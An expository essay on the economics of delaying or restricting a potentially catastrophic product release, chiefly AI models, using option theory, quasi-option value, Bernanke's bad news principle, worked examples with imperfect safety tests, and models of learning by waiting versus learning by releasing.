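# Delaying or restricting a risky release: option-like payoffs and poorly known probabilities of catastrophe

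## Release decisions and option-like payoffs

A release decision is the choice of whether, when and on what terms an organisation lets other people use something it has made. A drug company makes one when it brings a medicine to market, and an AI company makes one when it opens a new model to the public. Most of these decisions concern ordinary gains and losses. The decision is harder for a developer or its regulator when the product is probably safe but has a small, hard-to-measure chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe.

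A common argument for holding back a risky release is that the developer loses little by waiting, can still release later, and may avert an enormous loss. Traders buy financial options for the same pattern of payoffs, paying a small, known price for the chance of a large gain. The argument for delay borrows their reasoning, so it depends on whether that reasoning also applies to release decisions.

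The developer has four courses. It can release now. It can delay, which means releasing nothing for the moment and deciding again later. It can never release. Or it can make a restricted release, limited to some users, functions or conditions. Restriction comes in degrees. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compared four policies for an AI model that both attackers and defenders could use: controlled access under the developer's eye, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, public release of the model's weights with default safeguards, and public release with hardly any. (The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.)

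Published weights are the standard example of an irreversible release, because the developer cannot call the copies back. Commey therefore assigns the open-weight policies a one-time loss that controlled access does not incur in the baseline case. The model of technology regulation in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) represents irreversibility by assuming that the scale of a technology can never fall. In practice, a reversible release may still do irreversible harm, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't undo what people did with it in the meantime.

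The usual measure for comparing the four courses is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays 10 on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.

### A running example

Suppose releasing a model now yields +100 if the model is safe and −100,000 if it is dangerous. Only the proportions between payoffs matter. The model has a 0.05% (one in 2,000) chance of being dangerous. A delay lowers the payoff from a safe model to 90, since users get its benefits later. Never releasing the model yields 0.

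Write *p* for the chance of danger. Releasing now yields 100 with probability 1 − *p* and −100,000 with probability *p*, so its expected value is

100(1 − *p*) − 100,000*p* = 100 − 100,100*p*.

The expected value of releasing now equals zero, the value of never releasing, when *p* = 100/100,100. This break-even probability of catastrophe is about 0.1%, roughly twice the 0.05% in the example. At 0.05%, the formula gives 100 − 50.05 = 49.95, or about +50.

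| Course | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous | Expected value at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −100,000 | about +50 |
| Delay, then release whatever happens | +90 | −100,000 | about +40 |
| Delay, then decide | +90 if released | 0 if called off | depends on what the delay reveals |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only choice were between releasing now and never, expected value would favour releasing now, even though the possible loss is a thousand times the possible gain. Delay alone doesn't help, because a developer who waits and then releases regardless loses 10 and is no safer. The case for delay therefore depends on the third row.

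The payoffs in the table are meant to be society's, and a developer's own may differ considerably. In Commey's model, a private laboratory weighs its profit against only a share of the harm it causes. If the developer in the running example kept the whole gain of 100 but bore a tenth of the harm, its private break-even probability would be 100/10,100, or about 1%, ten times the social figure. It would therefore release some models that society should want it to withhold. Similarly, in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of early access for defenders, a laboratory that counts its private cost of waiting may choose a shorter early-access window than the one that is best for welfare.

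### How a call option works

A call option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike price, up to a set date. The buyer pays a nonrefundable fee, called the premium, for this right. Using the right is called exercising the option. The SEC's *An Introduction to Options* (2026), an investor bulletin by staff of the United States securities regulator, gives the example of a call option on an imaginary company's shares, which trade at $68. The strike price is $70 and the premium is $2.20 a share.

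If the price climbs to $80, the buyer can exercise, pay $70 for a share worth $80 and come out $7.80 ahead after the premium. If the price ends at $65, nobody would use a right to buy at $70, so the option expires and the buyer loses $2.20. The buyer would lose the same $2.20 if the shares ended at $30, or at nothing. The trade breaks even at $72.20. In symbols, with *S* for the final share price, the buyer's result is

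max(0, *S* − 70) − 2.20.

On a graph, this payoff is a flat line up to $70 and a rising one after it. Such a curve is convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between any two points on it never passes below it. As a result, a spread of possible prices is worth at least as much to the buyer as the average price for certain. If the shares will end at either $66 or $74, with equal chances, the average price is $70. The right to buy at $70 then pays either nothing or $4, which is $2 on average, slightly less than the premium. If the spread widens to $60 or $80, the average price is still $70, but the right pays either nothing or $10, which is $5 on average and well above the premium. Someone who owned the shares would gain nothing on average from the wider spread. The option's buyer gains because the loss had already reached its limit, so the extra fall costs nothing, while the extra rise counts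 in full.

This is why people say that uncertainty makes options more valuable. The accurate version is weaker. Rasmusen (2007), in *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?*, restates a theorem of the economist Robert Merton: if the average stays the same, a wider spread never lowers a call's value. It may well leave the value where it was. Take Rasmusen's case of an option with a strike price of $50 on an asset now worth $40. Shift some probability away from prices near $40 and towards two ranges, $10 to $15 and $45 to $49. The asset has become riskier, and the option is worth exactly what it was before, since the chances of ending above $50 haven't moved. (Rasmusen has since marked a number of the paper's results as false, but Merton's theorem and this exception to the popular version are both older than the paper.)

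The theorem also depends on how people value money in good times and bad. Jagannathan (1984), in *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities*, gave an example in which it fails for market prices. Rasmusen explains that an option may pay most when investors are already rich and care less about another dollar. This exception does little to weaken the case for delaying a dangerous release, because a delay pays off when the release would have caused a catastrophic loss and left people far from rich.

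### Delay as an option

An option-like payoff has a small, known maximum loss and a potentially large gain, because the holder can decide later whether to act. A developer who delays a release can be in this position. The cost of the delay, 10 in the running example, is the option's premium, and releasing later is exercising the option. If the developer finds nothing worrying during the delay, it releases and collects 90. If it finds a danger, it does not release and ends with 0, whereas an immediate release would have ended with −100,000.

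Compared with releasing now, a delay loses 10 if the model is safe, and saves 100,000 if the model is dangerous and the developer finds out in time. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has the same trade-off, with restraint today keeping open the option of halting later. The slower path turns out better if bad news comes, because the faster one can't be reversed, but if the news is good, the delay has given up gains unnecessarily.

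Rasmusen's exception matters here too. The option has value because news might change the decision, but much news would not. A delayed release breaks even when the chance of danger is 90/100,090, or about 0.09%. If a month of testing could move the estimate from 0.05% to 0.04% or 0.06% at most, the developer would release either way. The month would therefore have no quasi-option value, which is economists' term for the gain from keeping an irreversible choice open while information arrives.

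Delay also resembles a traded call less closely than it first appears. A premium is a single payment, fixed in advance, that the buyer loses whatever happens, whereas the loss from delay grows with time and, in the running example, arises only if the model turns out to be safe. Damodaran's *Valuation*, a set of lecture slides from 2012, values the option to put off a project by treating the cost of delay like a dividend, the income that shareholders receive and option holders miss. His example is Avonex, a multiple sclerosis drug with 17 years of patent left, so each year of waiting forfeits about one seventeenth of the value, or 5.89%. On his figures, launching at once would be worth $547 million ($3,422 million of expected income less $2,875 million of development cost), while the patent, valued as an option, is worth $907 million. The firm that owns the patent can therefore reasonably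 wait, but launching becomes the best course as the patent runs down. The dividend is probably the better comparison for releases, though calling the loss a premium does no harm so long as the delay has a known length.

### Releasing now as selling an option

Every option has a seller, who collects the premium and must fulfill the contract if the buyer exercises it. The buyer's gain is the seller's loss, and vice versa. In the SEC bulletin's example, the seller of the call gains at most $2.20 a share, but loses $7.80 a share if the price reaches $80 and more if it goes higher. The SEC warns in the bulletin that sellers of some kinds of options can face unlimited losses.

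Similarly, a developer that releases now earns 10 more than it would by waiting if the model is safe, but exposes the world to a loss of 100,000 if it isn't. In investment theory, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, as *Metis AI* (2026) summarises them, treat any commitment that is irreversible, uncertain in its outcome and flexible in its timing as the exercise of an option, which "kills" the option. The two descriptions are compatible, since a developer that releases at once exercises its option early and gives up the right to decline.

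An option seller who charges more than the average payout can still make money over time, and releasing now in the running example has an expected value of about +50. But the comparison shows how little a run of good results reveals about the risk. If the chance of a payout is one in 2,000, the seller will nearly always keep the premium and pay nothing. Similarly, a developer would probably see twenty uneventful releases in a row whether the chance of catastrophe per release was 0.05% or 0.5%.

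### What makes an option real

Economists call an option within a business or policy decision a real option, to distinguish it from one traded on an exchange. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, complained that managers were using the term for almost any investment made in steps. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models when firms should adopt AI and draws three conditions for a real option from Adner and Levinthal: a credible right to act later, a bounded loss, and a real decision at the later date.

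According to Damodaran, the right to act later has value only if it is exclusive. A patent holder can wait because the law keeps competitors from making the same product, but a firm in a perfectly competitive market has no valuable option because rivals will take any gain that appears. A developer that withholds a model while others release equivalents keeps only the option to release its own model, and can't control whether the capability spreads. Commey's analysis starts from the observation that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get the capability.

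A delay of known length meets the bounded-loss condition, but an open-ended one may not. If each further delay in the running example takes another 10 off the safe payoff, ten of them use up the whole gain of 100. The developer is then left with the value of never releasing, even if each delay seemed reasonable when it was made.

Adner and Levinthal were most concerned with the requirement of a real later decision. In their account, a staged investment is flexible because the investor can abandon it, which limits the loss. In Damodaran's example, an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 120 is a bad investment, with an expected value of −10, but it becomes a good one if the investor can take a small first step and stop if that goes badly. Adner and Levinthal found that firms are poor at stopping. Managers can confirm that a project works, but they can't prove that a failing one would never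 succeed with more time, more money or another market. Most projects also lack the fixed expiry date of an exchange-traded option. Executives with many projects can drop one without much pain, but that project's managers have their careers in it, a difference Adner and Levinthal describe as "holding the option" versus "being the option".

Applied to releases, their argument implies that a delay may last too long or end too soon. One bad finding can show that a model is dangerous, but no finite number of clean tests can show that it is safe. A cautious regulator can therefore always ask for another test, and a delay "until the model is proven safe" has no natural end. Inside the developer, the pressure is usually to launch. People whose bonuses and reputations depend on a launch may well go ahead when the delay is over, whatever the tests found. In that case, shown in the second row of the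 table, the developer loses 10 and gets no protection. Adner and Levinthal's remedy for firms is to fix milestones, deadlines and criteria for stopping before the project starts, which might also suit a delayed release. They admit that this has a drawback, because criteria written in advance leave out whatever the people who wrote them failed to foresee. Unforeseen dangers are a large part of the worry about a new kind of model.

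Option reasoning works best when the holder is waiting for outside information, as a shareholder waits for a price. It works less well when the holder can learn only by acting. Some dangers may come to light only in use, and a developer can't learn about those by waiting.

### Insurance, lottery tickets and bans

Some other arrangements also pair a small cost with a large possible gain or saving, and it is worth keeping them apart from options.

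Delaying a release helps only if the developer learns of the danger, or removes it, and acts accordingly before the release. Unlike insurance, delay doesn't compensate anyone after a loss. When an insured house burns down, the insurer pays the policyholder, who has no decision to make beyond filing the claim.

A lottery ticket has almost exactly the payoff graph of a call option, with a loss limited to the ticket price and an enormous possible gain, but the holder has nothing to decide after buying it. The shape of a payoff also does not determine whether its price is fair. A ticket that costs 2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a million returns 1 on average, so buying it is a poor use of money despite the large prize.

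A permanent ban, like a delay, prevents the catastrophe, but it removes the option to release later, so its value in the running example is 0 in every state. Tewari shows, in the setting of AI adoption, that waiting is never worse than permanent inaction if waiting costs nothing, because someone who waits can still decline at the end. If keeping the option open does cost something, such as salaries for the testing team or security for the unreleased weights, that result can fail, and giving up for good may be the better choice. A ban that a legislature could easily repeal is in practice a delay, and supporters of a delay that nobody intends to end should defend it as a ban.

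### The same argument for releasing

Advocates of release can make the same argument in reverse. Suppose that, in the running example, immediate release also has a one-in-2,000 chance of bringing a benefit worth 100,000 that a delay would forfeit, perhaps because the model would help to stop an epidemic in its first weeks. This adds 50 to the expected value of releasing now, which cancels the expected loss from catastrophe. Advocates can then call delay reckless because it risks losing a vast benefit for a gain of about 10 in reduced worry.

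Tewari's model has a milder version, in which a firm may deploy an AI system fully, run a small trial, or wait. The trial is also an option, because it costs a limited sum, the firm can abandon it, and what the firm learns raises the payoff from deploying later. A wider spread of possible futures raises the value of both the trial and waiting, so convexity alone doesn't determine which is better. The trial is better when what the firm learns is worth more than the trial costs. The loss is limited because the trial Tewari has in mind costs only the firm's own money, which wouldn't be true of a trial that might set off a catastrophe outside the firm.

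An asymmetry between a small loss and a huge gain is not enough to settle a decision, because almost any action can be described as having one. The decision also depends on how large the loss and gain are, how likely each is, and whether there will be a real choice to make later.

### The argument in four premises

Stated so that each part can be examined separately, the argument for holding back is this:

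1. The loss from releasing a dangerous model would be vast and irreversible.
2. Delay is cheap.
3. Delay brings information about the danger, or makes the eventual release safer.
4. The probability of catastrophe is not negligible.

Therefore the developer should hold back for now.

The third premise contains two separate claims, one about learning how dangerous a model is and the other about mitigation, which means making the eventual release safer. Only mitigation changes the model or the world it enters. Koh and Sanguanmoo's main results concern learning alone, and they then add mitigation by letting a technology turn from bad to good at some rate over time. Either would be enough for the argument, but if neither happens, the premium brings no benefit.

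The expected saving from a delay is the chance of danger, times the share of that danger the delay removes, times the size of the loss. In the running example, the chance times the loss is 0.0005 × 100,000 = 50. The delay costs about 10, so it must remove at least a fifth of the danger to break even, assuming it never blocks a safe model by mistake. If it cost 60, it would not be worthwhile even if it removed all the danger. At a cost of 10, even a delay that caught every dangerous model would cost more than it saved if the chance of danger were below about one in 10,000. In this example, then, "not negligible" in the fourth premise means a chance of at least about one in 10,000.

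The fourth premise, the chance of catastrophe, is also the one the developer knows least about. An estimate of the chance of a rare and unprecedented event could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. With every payoff unchanged, the developer should release at once if the chance is 0.005%, but wait if it is 0.05%, provided that waiting removes a fifth of the danger. If the chance is 0.5%, releasing now has an expected value of about −400, and never releasing would be better.

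## What waiting is worth when it brings information

Delaying a release can be worthwhile if it reveals whether a model is dangerous, even if nobody makes the model safer in the meantime. Economists worked out the value of such a delay in the 1970s, for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article the same year, studied irreversible projects whose damage was not yet known.

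### A two-period model

The owner of a forest can clear it now or keep it. Clearing is permanent, but an owner who keeps the forest can choose again later, when everyone will know what it is worth.

Write *C* for the later value of cleared land and *K* for the later value of a forest that the owner keeps. An owner who waits and then chooses with full knowledge always gets the larger of the two. On average this is worth

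E[max(*C*, *K*)],

where E stands for expected value. An owner who waits but learns nothing has to make one choice for all outcomes, and gets only the larger of the two averages:

max(E[*C*], E[*K*]).

The informed owner can't do worse on average, since they can ignore the information and choose as they would have without it. The difference between the two expressions is the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that it is never negative, using the same property that makes a spread of share prices valuable to the buyer of a call option. Taking the larger of two numbers is a convex operation, so taking the larger in each case and then averaging gives at least as much as averaging first and then taking the larger.

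The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may or may not prove valuable. An owner who keeps the forest throughout both periods gets 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who keeps it at first and clears it later gets 140 either way. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. Without information, the better plan is to keep the forest throughout, which is worth 190 on average. With information, the owner keeps a valuable forest and clears a poor one, for an average of (320 + 140)/2 = 230. The quasi-option value is the difference between these averages, 40.

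Now suppose that clearing the forest at once would yield 200. Keeping it for good would yield 190, so clearing it passes the conventional test with a net gain of 10. But the owner could also wait for more information before deciding, a plan worth 230, which the test leaves out because it treats the decision as now or never. A positive expected value therefore shows only that an irreversible act is better than never acting. To justify acting today, the act must also be better than waiting and deciding with more knowledge. Fisher concedes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, simply replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages.

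In the model, knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone clears the forest. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". This assumption fits cases where people learn by waiting, but not dangers that can be discovered only through release.

### A perfect test

In the running example, clearing the forest corresponds to releasing the model. Suppose that a delay allows a test that always distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one. The developer then gets 90 from releasing a safe model, or 0 from cancelling the release of a dangerous one. The expected value of waiting is 0.9995 × 90, or about 90, compared with about 50 for releasing now. If the delay brings no information, the developer releases the model anyway and the expected value is only about 40, so releasing now is better unless the developer has used the time for mitigation.

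Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, divides the value of waiting into two parts. The value of being able to act later without any news is about 40 here, and the value the news adds, called the quasi-option value, is about 50. Acting at once is best only if its advantage over never acting exceeds the sum of the two. Releasing now has an advantage of 50 over never releasing, which is less than the sum of 90, so the developer should wait.

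Sources differ over what to call these amounts. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from being able to postpone, which is 90 − 50 = 40 in the running example. Fisher argued that this was the same as quasi-option value. Traeger, building on a correction by two other economists, shows that the two can differ. Here they differ by 10, the cost of the delay. The OECD chapter prefers "quasi-option value" as the name for the net gain, so its quasi-option value here would be 40 rather than 50.

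A perfect test is worth waiting for if the delay would lose the developer less than about 50, the expected loss that the test removes. This limit is half the benefit of a safe release only because of the numbers chosen. If the chance of danger were 0.02%, the limit would be about 20.

### Why only bad news counts

Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment. In their basic example, as Fisher presents it, a firm can build a factory at a cost it can never recover. The factory's income is known for the first year, then moves permanently to either a higher or a lower level.

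Suppose the factory costs 800 and earns 100 in the first year, then either 150 or 50 a year with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, a permanent income is worth ten times its yearly amount, so building now yields 100 + 1,000 − 800 = 300 on average. If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the income is high, and then gains 150 + 1,500 − 800 = 850. This happens half the time, so waiting is worth half of 850, discounted by one year, or about 386. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now has a positive expected value.

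If the later income is always 50% above or below the first year's, the firm should build at once only if the first year's income is at least about 125. At this investment threshold, the factory's expected value is about 1,370, or 1.7 times its cost. Under the conventional rule, the firm would build as soon as the expected value passed its cost of 800.

If the first-year income is again 100 but the high income is 300 a year instead of 150, building now is worth 1,050 on average, three and a half times as much as before. Waiting is worth about 1,136, so it is still better by the same margin of 86. The increase in the high income adds the same amount to the value of both plans, because the firm collects that income whether it builds now or later. The plans differ in the first year's income, the interest saved by paying later, and the chance to avoid building a factory that will earn only 50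 a year.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a general rule for this. An investor should commit to an irreversible project if, and only if, the cost of delay is greater than

The value of the information gained by waiting equals the chance that the next news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of the mistake if there is one.

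Good news does not appear in the rule, so a project with a small positive expected value may be worth starting today while one with an enormous expected value should be delayed. The result became known as the bad news principle, and Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, traces it to the journal version of the paper, Bernanke (1983). Maoz also concludes that a regulation that cuts a firm's profits only when they are above its entry threshold makes the project less valuable but doesn't change when the firm should enter.

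In the running example, the mistake would be releasing a dangerous model, so with a perfect test the product is the same expected loss of 50, compared with a delay cost of 10. The benefit of a safe release doesn't affect this comparison. If that benefit were 1,000 rather than 100 and the delay cost were still 10, releasing now would be worth about 950 and waiting about 990, the same difference of 40. A developer therefore can't justify releasing now just by showing that its model will probably do a lot of good. It would have to show that the delay cost is high, which may well be true of a very beneficial model.

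### An imperfect test

Real tests miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe models it flags. For example, a developer might use a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, releasing the model if the result is clean and cancelling the release if the test flags it.

It is easiest to imagine a million models like the one in the example, of which 500 are dangerous.

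| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Safe | 49,975 | 949,525 | 999,500 |
| Total | 50,375 | 949,625 | 1,000,000 |

The 949,525 safe models that pass earn 90 each. The 100 dangerous ones that slip through lose 100,000 each. The flagged models earn nothing. Averaged over all million models, the payoff is 85.5 − 10, or about 75 per model. This is less than the 90 a perfect test would give, but still much better than the 50 from releasing now.

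Of the 50,375 flagged models, 400 are dangerous. A flagged model therefore has about a 0.8% chance of being dangerous, nearly nine times the 0.09% at which a delayed release breaks even. Releasing it would have an expected value of about −700, even though more than 99% of flagged models are safe and its developer could truthfully say that the alarm was probably false. After a clean result, the chance of danger falls to about one in 9,500.

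How good does the test have to be? The delay costs 10 if the model is safe. False alarms cost a further 5% of 90, or 4.5, so the total cost is 14.5. In return, the test removes a share of the expected loss of 50, and that share is its sensitivity. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if

50 × sensitivity > 14.5,

which means a sensitivity above about 29%. Even a test that misses seven dangerous models in ten would just earn back the cost of the delay. Without false alarms, the minimum would be 20%, the fifth of the danger that any delay costing 10 has to remove.

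The developer can also tolerate many false alarms. If the test has a sensitivity of 80%, it could flag up to about a third of safe models before releasing now became the better choice. At the original false-alarm rate of 5%, the developer should give up at most about 37 for the test, compared with 50 for a perfect one. The test can be this inaccurate and still be worth using because the possible loss is so large. These figures assume that the developer knows the test's error rates, and whether any actual safety test reaches 80% sensitivity is an empirical question.

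### Results that would change the decision

Information has value only if some possible result would change the decision. According to the OECD chapter, waiting likewise has no benefit if it can't resolve the ignorance. Bernanke argues that uncertainty affects when to invest only if time will reduce it.

An informative test is still worthless if a flag would not change the developer's decision. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by the test's sensitivity divided by its false alarm rate. To move the developer from releasing to calling off, it must raise the chance of danger from 0.05% to more than 0.09%, so the ratio has to exceed about 1.8. The test above has a ratio of 16. A test that also catches 80% of dangerous models but flags half of the safe ones has a ratio of only 1.6. Its flag raises the chance of danger to about 0.08%, so the developer should release anyway. A developer that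 called off the release whenever this test flagged the model would end up with about 35, less than the 40 from delaying and ignoring the flags.

The value of a test also depends on how likely danger seemed beforehand. In the following table, the developer makes the best use of whatever it learns, which may mean not releasing. Never releasing is worth 0 in every row.

| Chance of danger | Release now | Delay, no information | Delay, 80% sensitivity and 5% false alarms | Delay, perfect test |
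|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 95 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| 0.05% | 50 | 40 | 75 | 90 |
| 0.5% | −400 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The imperfect test helps only in the middle row. When the initial chance of danger is 0.005%, it stays below 0.09% even after a flag, so the developer would release whatever the result. When the initial chance is 0.5%, even a clean result lowers it only to about 0.11%, which is still too high, so the developer would never release. Waiting for this test is the best course only when the initial chance is between about 0.02% and 0.43%. Near the edges of this range, small improvements to the test can matter. With a sensitivity of 85%, a clean result would justify release even at an initial chance of 0.5%.

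In the bottom row, only good news could change the decision, because the developer would otherwise never release. This doesn't contradict the bad news principle, which concerns the choice between acting now and waiting. At a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the developer shouldn't release now, so the choice is between waiting and giving up.

An imperfect test does limit the principle in another way. Suppose again that a safe release is worth 1,000 and a delay costs 10. A delayed release now breaks even when the chance of danger is nearly 1%. A flag from the 80% test raises the chance to only 0.8%, so the developer would release regardless and the test has no value. The benefit of a safe release matters here because most flagged models are safe. The larger that benefit, the higher the chance of danger must be after a flag for the developer to cancel the release.

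A new result moves an estimate more when the estimate rests on little evidence. Bernanke pictures an investor's belief as an urn in which the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of success. Each new observation adds one marble, white or black. One marble shifts the share noticeably in an urn of ten but barely in an urn of a thousand. The investor with few marbles therefore has more to learn from the next observation and should be slower to commit, even if the share is the same in both urns. Likewise, two developers might both put the chance of danger at 0.05%, one after long experience with similar models and the other from little more than a guess. The second has more reason to wait, provided that waiting would bring evidence.

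Few studies have measured quasi-option value. According to the OECD, a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. By contrast, in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people implicitly wanted for committing at once, rather than waiting a year to learn more, was over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents, and it measured what people say they want, which may differ from what the information would be worth to them. The Costa Rican result seems the more useful warning for release decisions, because an error in the assumed loss or its probability changes the value of waiting in direct proportion.

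### Why learning does not always call for caution

In the running example, the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting. It raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of releasing now at 50, because a developer that has already released can't use what it learns. More generally, when a choice is all-or-nothing, society should be more careful while better knowledge is on its way. This may not hold for activities that come in degrees, as most do, including restricted releases. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, noted that some results about option value need modifying when development can take any level between none and full.

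In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether people should consume less of a possibly toxic good today if they expect a more informative scientific report on it later. In their model, some of what people consume in the first period remains in the environment, and the damage in the second period is proportional to the accumulated amount. Before the second period, scientists report on how toxic the good is, and people adjust their consumption.

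Larry Epstein had published a general test for such problems in 1980. Better information makes people's later beliefs vary more widely, though the average belief stays the same. The test depends on how the future value of one more unit consumed today changes with those beliefs. If the relationship is concave, meaning its graph bends downwards, a wider spread of beliefs lowers the average future value, and people should consume less today. If it is convex, they should consume more. If it is neither, the answer varies from case to case. Gollier and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell which of these applies when pollution accumulates.

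They found that the prospect of better knowledge has two opposing effects on current consumption. People will be able to adapt their later consumption to the true danger, which makes them better off on average, so they can worry less and consume more now. But their later exposure will also vary more, depending on what scientists find, and cautious people prepare for a less certain future by consuming less now.

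The balance depends on two features of the utility function *v*, which gives the welfare that people get from each level of consumption. Risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly they save when their future income becomes riskier. Better information justifies more caution today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion:

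*P* ≥ 2*A*.

For the utility functions that economists use most often, *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*, where *c* is consumption and γ is relative risk aversion. The condition then becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, which holds only if γ is at most 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and say that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the high returns on shares. If γ is above 1, and nothing else constrains later choices, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of a possibly toxic good today. The condition determines whether better information raises or lowers consumption today for that family of utility functions, for small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of harm. In other cases, better information can do either.

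Irreversibility favours caution. Gollier and colleagues add the constraint that people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays, and simulate the effect of better information. With γ at 0.5, better information cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ at 2, the effect of irreversibility opposes the effect that better information has on its own. Some improvements in information then reduce consumption today, while further ones increase it.

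This result matters more for restricted and staged releases than for publishing a model's weights. If the harm from a model builds up with the number of users, and the developer can cut that number later, good research under way might justify somewhat wider use now. The running example has no such middle course, and it adds up payoffs without any aversion to risk. Economists still disagree about how often the exceptions matter. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility and learning favour flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another.

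Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's work on climate policy, in which society cannot quickly dismantle pollution controls that turn out to be unnecessary. In his model, the prospect of learning more can favour weaker controls at first, because the money spent on strong ones could not be recovered. The same could apply to a developer or regulator if holding back requires expensive facilities or a law that is hard to repeal. To keep their options open, they would then need to avoid committing early to either the restriction or the release.

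## What only release can teach

A developer can learn some things about an AI model without releasing it, as the two-period model assumes. It can attack its own model, study how it works inside and follow outside research. This is learning by waiting. But if a harm comes from the way millions of people use the AI model, the developer may discover it only through learning by releasing, and a delay would then provide no information about it.

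*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, raises the objection that the case for a pause depends on learning during it. If nobody can learn anything in that time, only people who are already very worried have a reason to support one. The summary's examples of harms are misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, all of which are hard to assess before a product reaches the market.

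Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, explains that testing in advance works when conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside, as they do reasonably well for drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A study of AI in schools might find that it makes assessment harder and demotivates students, but miss the new ways of learning that would develop over several years. Conversely, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it.

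Testers can discover some dangers without a release. For example, they can find out in private whether a model gives competent help with breaking into a computer network. It is much harder for them to find out how often people would use that help and how well the victims would defend themselves.

### Two models of adoption

Economists have modelled both kinds of learning and given nearly opposite advice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, the disaster arrives at a random date that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology and avoid the damage, while others are stuck with the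 new one.

Every quiet year makes a disaster less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and such a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. A sector should switch when its current yearly gain from the new technology is greater than

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the loss from being stuck).

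Here *μ* is the chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which such a disaster arrives, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the example, their product starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, so a sector should switch once a year's gain exceeds half a percent of the loss.

The sectors that would suffer least switch first, and the others follow faster and faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%. In this model, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because the damage grows with its power, and because more of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. These timelines are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential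 risk, to allow for lesser disasters, and they acknowledge that their parameter values are hugely uncertain.

In Gans's two-period model, a planner chooses what share of the possible uses of AI to allow in each period. If AI is harmful, allowing a share *x* in the first period reveals the harm with probability *x*. The planner can therefore discover the harm in that period only by allowing some uses, and is sure to discover it only by allowing all of them.

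| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans |
|---|---|---|
| Source of news | Time, at the same rate whatever the level of adoption | Adoption, with more use bringing more news |
| Choice | Which sectors switch, and when | What share to allow in each of two periods |
| Benefits and damage | Both grow as the technology improves | Both stay the same per unit of use |
| Going back | Each sector may get stuck, with a fixed chance | Always possible in one version, never in the other |
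| Attitude to risk | Neutral | Neutral |
| Advice | Adopt slowly, then faster | Often adopt faster, above all if going back is possible |

The models differ in several ways, so comparing their conclusions doesn't isolate the effect of learning. Gans therefore also put Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning", into his own model. The next table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with a planner who expects to learn nothing. An optimistic planner is one who puts the chance of harm below the break-even probability.

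| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by releasing | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

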